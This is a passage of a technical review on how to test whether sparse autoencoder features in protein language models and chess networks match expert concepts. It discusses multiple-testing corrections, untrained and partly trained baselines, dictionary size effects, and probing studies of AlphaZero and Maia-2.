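With 4.4 million pairs, a *p*-value of 0.001 is also far too weak. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests, here giving about 0.00000001, which is too small to measure with any practical number of reshuffles. A common solution is to record only the best score among all the pairs in each reshuffle. To count as real, a match must then beat 95% of those best scores, which accounts for the full size of the search, including the choice among five thresholds.

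Simon and Zou used permutations to test whether a feature's active positions lie close together in the folded protein. They averaged each feature's activation within 6 ångströms of its most active amino acid, compared the result with random permutations of the same protein, and applied a Bonferroni correction. They reported no *p*-values for the matches with Swiss-Prot terms.

Kendiukhov used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction for Geneformer. Its 5% limit on false matches applies to pairs of a feature and a term, not to labelled features. At that limit, about 16,800 of the 336,067 matches would be false. If they all fell on features that also had real matches, the share of labelled features would not change. If each fell on a different feature with no other match, they would account for 39% of the 43,241 labelled features. Applying the correction to each feature separately would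 prevent this, because at most about 5% of the features with no real match would then get a label.

### A significant match can be a weak one

In a large sample, even a slight association is statistically significant. Suppose a sample contains 10 million amino acids, a term applies to 1% of them, and a feature is active on 10,000. By chance, about 100 of those 10,000 would carry the term. If 200 do, the overlap is about ten standard deviations above the number expected if positions are independent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the feature's precision is only 2%, which means the term would be the wrong label for 98% of the amino acids on which the feature is active. Setlur and colleagues report a similar gap between significant and strong matches for their geometric annotations.

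A match can also be strong without being significant. If a term applies to only two regions in the sample and a feature is active in both and nowhere else, the match has an F1 score of 1.0, but with thousands of features to choose from, this may well be luck. Simon and Zou reduced this risk by excluding rare terms. A label therefore needs both a minimum match strength and a test against chance.

### Shuffling the network's weights

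For their untrained baseline, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix and bias of ESM-2. This kept the model's size and values but removed the arrangement that training had produced. They then repeated the whole procedure on the shuffled model, from training the autoencoders to counting the matches.

No feature of the shuffled model matched any of the biological concepts, compared with up to 2,548 features per layer in the real model. But hundreds of the shuffled model's features were strongly associated with single types of amino acid. A shuffled network still receives a different input for glycine than for leucine, so its activations still differ, and an autoencoder can pick up that difference even though the network learned nothing.

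The real ESM-2 has features for glycine with F1 scores of 0.995 and 0.990, close to the maximum of 1. These scores are not evidence that ESM-2 learned any biology, because a shuffled network also yields features for amino acid types. A feature for zinc fingers would be better evidence, even with a much lower score, because the shuffled network has no similar feature.

Simon and Zou tried twenty autoencoder settings per layer on the real model and only six on the shuffled one, so the real model had more chances to produce a dictionary that agreed with Swiss-Prot. This can hardly explain the result, since the real model had thousands of matches and the shuffled one had none, but it could matter in a study where the gap is small.

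Shuffling the weights shows that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, but not that they depend on what the autoencoder learned. The real model's activations contain a lot of biological information, so some directions through them would match a term even if chosen at random. Single neurons give some idea of this, since up to 46 of the 320 in a layer (about 14%) matched a concept without an autoencoder. Measuring how much the autoencoder adds would require comparing it with an untrained dictionary of 10,240 features on the real model.

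### Leaving the dictionary untrained

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) made this kind of comparison in *RumiFold*. RumiFold is a general-purpose chat model trained to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what proteins do. Its input includes a list of numbers for each amino acid from another network, ESM-C. While predicting the fold, RumiFold stores further numbers for each amino acid in a "memory", which it reads when it answers. Lu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on part of this memory. For comparison, they trained others of the same size on the memory from before the model had learned to predict Gene Ontology terms, and on the ESM-C input.

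Lu and colleagues compared the features with Swiss-Prot annotations on 100,000 proteins, using 562 concepts that apply to single amino acids or stretches of them and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A longer list of concepts gives each feature more chances to match one by accident. If an unrelated feature and concept had a one in 100,000 chance of matching, a feature would match at least one of 433 concepts 0.4% of the time, but at least one of 9,276 concepts almost 9% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore labeled a feature with a concept only if the feature predicted that concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

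| Autoencoder trained on | Features labelled | Domain, repeat and motif concepts covered (of 179) | Binding-site concepts covered (of 141) | Active-site concepts covered (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold memory, before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold memory, after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Untrained dictionary | 1.1% | not given | not given | not given |

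The percentages count only live features. If chance matches are as common in the trained dictionary as in the untrained one, 1.1 of the 13.7 percentage points, or about one label in twelve, are accidental. The figures don't identify which labels those are, but the great majority must have come from training the dictionary.

The ESM-C input has the highest labelled share and the lowest concept coverage. Most of its labelled features detect protein families, so many of them add to the share without covering any new binding site or active site. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to fold adds features for functional sites, and most of the increase appeared before any Gene Ontology training. The dictionaries are all the same size, so the number of features cannot explain the difference. But the counts are small, and Lu and colleagues do not give coverage for the untrained dictionary or repeat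 the training to see how much the counts vary. The rise from 7 to 19 active-site concepts is more convincing than the rise from 7 to 13.

Most of the labelled features in RumiFold's memory also detect a family or domain and are active on a few amino acids in each member. About one in a hundred is specific to a kind of amino acid site. One is active on the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 score 0.96), another on cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75), and a third on the cysteines of iron–sulfur clusters (0.64).

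Lu and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because they count a missing annotation as a "no", although gaps in a database can also make an F1 score too high. They also say they have not yet removed or added any feature to see how the model's answers change.

### Larger dictionaries cover more terms by chance

A long vocabulary inflates the labelled share, and a large dictionary inflates concept coverage in the same way. If each unrelated feature has a probability $q$ of matching a given term, the probability that at least one of $n$ features matches it is

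$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, a dictionary of 128 features would cover about 1% of the terms by chance, one of 4,096 features about 34%, and one of 10,240 features about 64%.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. Their vocabularies were 312 attributes of birds, such as the shape of the bill, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each concept, they found the feature, or combination of up to three features, with the highest F1 score, and averaged the scores over all concepts. With an untrained autoencoder, the average rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both networks and both sets of images.

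They propose to subtract the untrained score from the trained one at each dictionary size:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{rng}}$$

Here $F_{1,\text{rng}}$ is the score of an autoencoder of the same size with random weights. After this correction, larger dictionaries were no longer always better. On the bird attributes with CLIP, three common types of autoencoder scored best with 512, 256 and 2,048 features, and did worse at larger sizes.

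The correction applies to the average over all concepts, so it cannot show which individual labels are accidental. Finding those requires comparing each feature with the untrained dictionary, as Lu and colleagues did. Still, the matching scores did better than some measures that do not use human labels. Klotz and colleagues found that a popular score for how consistent a feature's images are hardly changed when they replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one. They also found that another score, which compares each image's neighbours before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained one.

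Subtracting a baseline does not remove matches that are real but mislabelled. In one dictionary, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. The feature probably responds to tennis, but its match with "sports ball" would still pass a test against chance because tennis pictures usually contain a ball.

To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute or object and checked whether the matched features changed as expected. For one type of autoencoder trained on birds, the matching score kept rising as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Apparently, many of the extra matches in the larger dictionaries were to something that accompanies the attribute rather than to the attribute itself.

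### Baselines that learn only in part

A completely untrained dictionary is an easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) designed harder baselines by training autoencoders with one part held at or near its random starting values. They used language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and dictionaries of at least 73,728 features.

In the *frozen decoder*, the autoencoder's feature directions stay random, and training changes only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, and training changes only the directions and the activation thresholds.

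These results are averages over three training runs of one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The frozen-decoder results come from the version whose random directions follow the overall spread of real activations.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
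| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing columns show how accurately one or five features identify concepts such as a person's profession or a review's sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and then use those descriptions to predict when the features would be active. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on this test, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90.

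They conclude that passing the usual tests does not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They argue that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance, the same inflation that Klotz and colleagues measured. But their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained autoencoder in every column. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing.

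The trained autoencoders were usually better, too. Across layers and models, their advantage was statistically significant for variance explained in all 30 comparisons, for probing with one feature in 21 of 30, and for editing in 20 of 30. Again, the size of an advantage did not determine whether it was significant. At layer 19, an advantage of 0.020 in editing was significant because the runs varied so little, while the advantage of 0.029 over the frozen decoder in probing at layer 12 was not.

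The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would take a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any given true feature, but that does not rule out such learning. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with such a feature. Probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so freedom of movement can explain only part of the result.

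For expert labels, the frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines, because a label depends on where a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. The other two baselines have encoders that learn freely, so their features may really detect a concept even though their directions are random. The frozen encoder scored 0.638 in probing, which is 0.138 above guessing, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.221 above guessing. Random activation patterns therefore gave more than 60% of the trained autoencoder's advantage on this test. Lu and colleagues' untrained dictionary produced only 8% as many labels as the trained one. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a few chance matches affect probing much more, because it uses the best feature among tens of thousands, while a labelled share counts all of them.

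Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. They also answer the objection that features may be meaningful in groups rather than individually. When the probe used five features, the best baselines came within 3% to 8% of the trained autoencoders. They also argue that people who label or remove single features need each one to be meaningful by itself.

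A separate experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth 43%, mostly the common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a dictionary that is largely wrong. It may also lack a feature for a rare expert term that the network represents.

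### Do labels survive retraining?

If quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, a second training run may produce a different dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, examine when this happens. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the features.

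Two encoders can share the same feature directions but assign different feature strengths to the same activation. For example, a dictionary might contain the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is the sum of the first two directions with strengths of 1.4 each, and also the sum of the last two with strengths of 1 each. Both versions use two features and reconstruct the activation perfectly. If one encoder uses the first pair and another the second, a feature that matches "zinc finger" under one encoder may not activate on zinc fingers under the other. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries this ambiguity is unavoidable, however accurate the reconstruction.

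According to their summary of earlier experiments, the directions are sometimes fairly similar from one run to the next, but the activations often are not. They cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) for the unstable activations. Unstable activations are the more serious problem for labels, because every matching rule compares annotations with activations.

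Nelson and colleagues trace the instability to several causes. Standard autoencoders allow only positive strengths, so they often need two opposite directions for one contrast. Directions that are active together may be too similar to separate, and the usual encoder, little more than one matrix multiplication, may be too simple to find the best combination of directions. Their modified autoencoder allows negative strengths and keeps features that are active together more distinct. They report that it is more stable and reconstructs activations better than the standard version.

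Summary figures can stay nearly the same across training runs even when the features change. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the variance explained by a trained autoencoder differed by only about 0.001 between runs, but this doesn't show whether the runs found the same features. Similarly, the labelled share could be 14% in every run while the labels belong to different terms each time. With an expert vocabulary, researchers can easily check for this by comparing the lists of covered terms from several runs, without pairing up the features themselves. Terms that appear on every list are good evidence about the network, while those on only one list may be chance matches or real concepts that the autoencoder finds only sometimes.

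### What to look for before believing a labelled share

| Check | Simon and Zou on ESM-2 | Lu and colleagues on RumiFold |
|---|---|---|
| Second test on held-out proteins | Yes | Yes |
| Same procedure on a network that learned nothing | Shuffled weights; no biological concepts matched | None reported |
| Untrained dictionary on the real network | None reported | Yes for the labelled share, not for concept coverage |
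| Minimum strength of a match | F1 above 0.5 | Better than the untrained dictionary |
| Same terms found in repeated training runs | None reported | None reported |

The baseline should have the same number of features and terms as the real dictionary, and the researchers should have tried as many settings on it as on the real one. Readers should also check which terms the labels use and which features are left out of the labelled share, because dropping inactive features raises it. If many of the labels only name something already present in the input, such as the type of amino acid, the share can be high even for a network that has learned very little.

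## How much of a chess network do known chess concepts account for?

Researchers can use simple probes to read most of the chess concepts they have tried from a strong chess network's activations. They know much less about what share of the network's features chess concepts can label, because most studies start with known concepts and look for them in the network. Where researchers have compared an autoencoder's features with facts about the board, the best single features matched those facts far less closely than probes did.

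### Probing AlphaZero for 209 concepts

McGrath and colleagues tested AlphaZero for 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and 116 they wrote themselves. The Stockfish concepts are variants of 13 scores, such as mobility and king safety, for different players and phases of the game. One of the custom concepts is true if an unpinned knight attacks two pieces of greater value, and another counts a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's only bishop.

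They picked 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and sampled their training and test positions from the rest. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

Each layer offers a probe 16,384 numbers, enough to fit accidents of the training positions. To prevent this, the researchers chose the weights that minimise

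$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$. The penalty, with weight $\lambda$, pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to predict the concept from a small fraction of the neurons. They scored graded concepts with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat{c}_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}$$

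where $\hat{c}_n$ is the prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and 75% accuracy scores 0.5. They followed AlphaZero through a training run of one million steps.

### Which concepts appear, where and when

The most complex concept on the list is Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other scores. Early in training, McGrath and colleagues could hardly predict it. Accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards $r^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run of AlphaZero gave very similar results.

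Concepts that involve possible moves build up over several layers. Each convolution in AlphaZero combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop on a long diagonal takes several layers to cross the board. A threat of mate in one by the opponent becomes more predictable all the way through the network. This amounts to a limited form of lookahead inside the network, separate from the search AlphaZero runs during play.

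For other concepts, probe accuracy peaks in an early layer and then falls sharply. These include Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance. The imbalance score, for example, rewards a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Either way, an auditor who probed only the last layer would miss it.

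Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on the bishop's colour, were hard to predict even in the best layer, and a few scored near zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. The researchers suspect that the penalty is partly responsible, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a pawn concept may need more weights than the penalty allows.

The result for material shows that the sparsity penalty can make a probe miss a concept that the layer contains. Material is the difference between the two sides' total piece values, with a pawn counting 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9. This difference is an exact weighted sum of the network's input, which records where every piece stands, so a probe without the penalty could compute it perfectly from the input. The sparse probe could predict it only after AlphaZero had trained, because the trained network stores the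 difference compactly. A low score therefore shows that the layer doesn't hold a concept in compact form, but the layer may still contain it.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not have to allow for such captures, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to allow for them. These 12 positions are scored as errors, although the probe's figure is probably closer to the truth.

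### Predicting AlphaZero's own evaluation

AlphaZero's network also produces an evaluation $v$ of each position, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict it from the concepts alone, without using the activations:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{c} + b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ lists the values of several concepts in a position, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per concept, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted new weights at each stage of training to see which concepts mattered when.

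When the only inputs were the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, after 128,000 training steps the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn. When the inputs were six Stockfish scores, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000, which is also when many concepts became readable from the network's layers. Space began to matter late and received a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

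Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, found a similar order before he saw the other results. He studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero, 100 for each pairing. He thought the version at 16,000 training steps lost to the one at 32,000 because it misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

These results show only a correlation between the concepts and how AlphaZero evaluates and plays. The weights also do not show how much of the evaluation the six scores leave unexplained. Another experiment gives a rough idea of what is missing. The researchers split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any concept list. Some of the 720 patterns were easy to interpret, such as a count of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained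 unexplained.

### Does the probe find the concept or compute it?

The main objection to this kind of study is that a successful probe may reveal little about the network. The probe itself could compute the concept, or it could detect information that the network never uses.

Every concept in the study is a function of the position, and the input describes the position completely, so a powerful enough probe could compute any of the concepts from the input alone. But a sparse weighted sum cannot detect that a knight forks a queen and a rook unless an earlier layer has already combined the locations of the three pieces.

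McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the input. If a concept is much easier to predict from layer 10 than from the input, the layers in between must have made it more accessible. Comparing stages of training serves as an untrained baseline. Because the positions and the type of probe stay the same, only changes in AlphaZero can explain a rise in accuracy between stages.

As a further control, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concepts. This control is weak because nothing about a position predicts its random number, so even a very powerful probe would fail on new positions. The control could reveal a faulty test, but it could not show whether a probe was computing concepts itself instead of reading them from the network.

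None of these controls shows that AlphaZero uses a concept. The researchers acknowledge that a probe may have found something that only correlates with the concept. The usual test is to change one concept and see how the output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger leaves the king in check. Changing the activations directly would avoid this problem, but the researchers warn that it could push the network into states that never occur in play.

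### Using board games to grade autoencoders

If a program can compute every term in a vocabulary, the vocabulary can also serve as an answer key for autoencoders. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tried this with two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must keep track of where the pieces are.

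For chess, the researchers tested autoencoder features against 768 facts such as "there is a knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They also used a separate list of strategic properties, including forks and pins. For Othello, they used 128 facts. They trained over 500 autoencoders for each game on the activations after the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each, and scored them on two measures.

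They call the first measure coverage. For each term $g$ in the answer key $\mathcal{G}$, it takes the feature $f_i$ and threshold $t$ with the highest F1 score, and then averages these scores over all terms:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(f_i, t;\, g)$$

This metric averages scores across terms instead of counting matched terms, so it doesn't measure concept coverage, despite its name. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the terms have a perfect feature and the rest have none, or that every term has one that scores 0.5.

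The second measure, board reconstruction, tests whether the features can recover the board together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues identified, for each feature, facts about the board that were true at least 95% of the time when it was active. On another 1,000 games, they predicted each fact whenever any of its features was active, and calculated the F1 score of the predicted board. They left out pieces still on their starting squares. Counting those pieces would inflate the score, because early in a game the move number alone is enough to guess where most pieces stand. An autoencoder trained on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 with those pieces and 0.01 without them.

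| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A more detailed list in the same paper gives lower board-state scores for chess (0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

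Reconstruction is higher than coverage because many features stand for combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose there is a knight on f3 in 1,000 positions, and four features are each active in a different 250 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is only 0.40. No single feature would qualify for the label "knight on f3", although the dictionary contains that information because the four together are active in all 1,000 positions.

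Probes have the advantage of training on the labels, which the autoencoder never sees. But their near-perfect scores show that the layer contains the facts, so the dictionary must be at fault for most of the gap. The results for strategic properties are less clear:

| Property | Linear probe (F1) | Best feature (F1) | Best feature, model with random weights (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
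| Bishop pair | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Even the probes did poorly on forks and pins. Karvonen and colleagues think the model may not represent these properties linearly, and say further experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all.

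The features of the model with random weights show that a good score can be misleading. The bishop pair scores 0.81 in that model, probably because players lose bishops as the game goes on, so the move number helps predict whether a player still has both. The score for being able to give check may simply come from a feature that is always active. Such a feature has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the fraction $p$ of positions with the property, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. If the player can give check in 35% of positions, the feature scores 0.52 without containing any information, and the trained model's 0.54 is hardly any better.

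Dictionaries with 8,192 features got better grades than those with 4,096, while the usual measures, which use no labels, showed no difference. But the random-weight results are not broken down by dictionary size, so part of the gain could be the chance effect that Klotz and colleagues later measured in image networks. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found another difficulty when comparing eight kinds of autoencoder on an Othello model. At their default settings, the average number of active features ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so a difference between two kinds could come from this number rather than their design.

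### Maia-2 and other recent chess networks

The Maia-2 network predicts the move a human player of a given rating would choose, including mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used chess concepts to choose autoencoders for Maia-2, then tested whether the autoencoders' features affect its moves.

They trained an autoencoder for each of the network's two main blocks and graded it repeatedly on 93 labelled concepts. These concepts are 64 piece-location facts and 29 properties of the board, such as checks and open files, and are different from the 93 Stockfish scores. The grade was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a feature is more active in a random position with the concept than in a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For each block they kept the version with the best combined score, and both had 16,384 features. This selection favors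 autoencoders whose features match the vocabulary, as did Simon and Zou's choice of autoencoders for ESM-2.

They also trained probes for a separate list of 172 concepts, which were right about 96% of the time on new positions. The probes' accuracy was almost the same whichever rating they gave Maia-2, but its moves changed substantially. On positions chosen because Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4% for 1800 to 1999. The probes could therefore read the concepts almost as well when Maia-2 failed to act on them, which illustrates the objection to probing in a real network.

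Jiao and colleagues then amplified up to 20 of the features that best matched a relevant concept, multiplying their strengths by 2 to 20. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features. The labelled features can therefore influence the moves, but the result does not show how much Maia-2 relies on them, because an amplified feature may be far stronger than in normal use. Retraining only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, raised the share of best moves to 82.8%, so the activations contained much more useful information than the network was using.

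The 96% average accuracy comes from test sets in which half the positions have the concept. If a concept occurs in only 2% of ordinary positions and a probe is right 96% of the time whether or not the concept is present, only about one in three of its positive predictions will be correct. The average also depends on which concepts are included, and 128 of the 172 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders.

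*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) calculates how the moves that each layer of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network modelled on AlphaZero, would favor would change each Stockfish score. This shows which concepts those moves promote, but the paper doesn't look for the concepts in the activations, and a layer could favor moves that improve king safety without having any feature for it.

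*Chessformer* (2026) comes closer to starting with the network's features and looking for the concepts they match. It reports a transcoder with 8,192 features for Maia-3. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its activations. Many of the features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and activate most strongly on the squares involved. These interpretations come from the positions that activate each feature most, with annotated examples for the first 20 features per layer, so they do not establish what share of the features match known chess concepts.

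### Why chess is the easiest case, and where it misleads

A program can compute every known chess concept for every position, so missing labels can't explain why a feature dictionary fails to recover some of those concepts, as happened in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can also collect as many examples of a rare concept as they need.

Known chess concepts may describe chess poorly. Many of them are rules of thumb that programmers wrote to help an engine win. McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's overall threat score from AlphaZero's activations only moderately well, but did much better with specific threats, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen. AlphaZero may represent the individual threats but weigh them differently than Stockfish does.

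Other terms are categories that people use for teaching. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, took six themes, such as knight outposts and center control, from a suite of 1,500 positions labelled by experts. They probed for these themes in a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% in deep ones, which they interpret as a drift toward "alien" representations. But the deep layers may store the themes in a form their probes cannot detect, as may also happen in AlphaZero. The labels are also a problem, because if a position labelled "knight outposts" also has an open file, it is wrong to use it as a negative example for open files. Computed chess concepts avoid this problem of missing labels.

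They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. They report a drop of 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the drops in their results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average about 7.6. Some decline is expected, because the network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. With only 40 Chess960 positions per theme, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

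Existing lists of chess concepts cannot include concepts that players do not have yet. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites work that extracted such concepts from AlphaZero, and work that used contrastive autoencoders to study good and bad lines of play.

The easiest terms to check describe facts about the board rather than strategy. A network can represent the location of every piece and still have no feature for a weak king. The significance of a piece-location feature also depends on the network's input. Karvonen and colleagues' models receive only lists of moves, so a feature for a knight on f3 is evidence that the model learned to track the pieces. Maia-2 receives the location of every piece as part of its input, so a feature that matches a piece location may only repeat that input. Most of the 93 concepts that Jiao and colleagues used to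 choose Maia-2's dictionaries are piece locations.

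## How much of a protein model do UniProt and InterPro account for?

Programs can't compute protein terms as they can chess concepts, so every count depends on what curators have recorded. In the smallest version of ESM-2, one of the more studied protein language models, terms from Swiss-Prot, the curated part of UniProt, label at most about a quarter of the features in any one layer. Between 15% and 49% of the terms have a matching feature, depending on the model's size and the autoencoder, and most of these terms name protein domains. None of these counts includes InterPro, which Simon and Zou consulted for individual cases such as the Nudix motif. InterPro has far more entries than the few hundred Swiss-Prot terms, so it would probably label some of the features they leave unlabelled.

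A protein language model learns by filling in gaps. Training hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model gives each possible amino acid a probability at every hidden position. According to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, training ESM-2 minimises a quantity that for one sequence is

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_i$ is the true amino acid at position $i$, and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the rest of the sequence. Giving the true amino acid a probability of 0.05, as a model would by guessing evenly among 20 amino acids, adds 3.0 to the sum, while a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. If a hidden position holds one of the cysteines that bind the zinc ion in a zinc finger, a model that detects the zinc finger from the surrounding sequence can give cysteine a high probability. ESM-2 was trained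 on about 65 million distinct sequences without any annotations, so its matches with Swiss-Prot come from patterns in the sequences.

### A quarter of the features and a third of the terms

In the best layer of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, Simon and Zou found that 2,548 of the dictionary's 10,240 features, or 25%, matched a Swiss-Prot term. They report that the terms label less than 20% of features across layers, which is consistent with 25% in the best layer if the other layers have fewer matches. The features of a single layer covered up to 143 of the 433 terms, or 33%.

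Without an autoencoder, at most 46 of a layer's 320 neurons (14%) matched a term, and they covered 15 terms (3%). A feature is therefore less than twice as likely as a neuron to have a label, but the features cover almost ten times as many terms. Features also repeat terms more often. If the highest counts come from the same layer, each covered term labels an average of about 18 features, compared with three neurons. Simon and Zou attribute the repetition to features that detect something more specific than the term describes.

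These counts come from the first version of their preprint. A later review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features instead of 2,548, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. That would lower the labelled share in the best layer to 23%. The abstract of the revised preprint omits the exact counts and refers to thousands of features per layer and hundreds of concepts.

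### What a larger model adds

Parsan and colleagues used the same scoring rule to compare the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 with the 3-billion-parameter version. Concept coverage rose from 72 or 95 of 476 Swiss-Prot terms in the small model to 233 (48.9%) in the large one. The table breaks down the gain by kind of term. Its ranges cover the two types of autoencoder, and its last row is the total minus the rows above it.

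| Kind of term | Terms | Matched, 8 million parameters | Matched, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 50–72 | 193–195 |
| Regions | 55 | 10–13 | 19–20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
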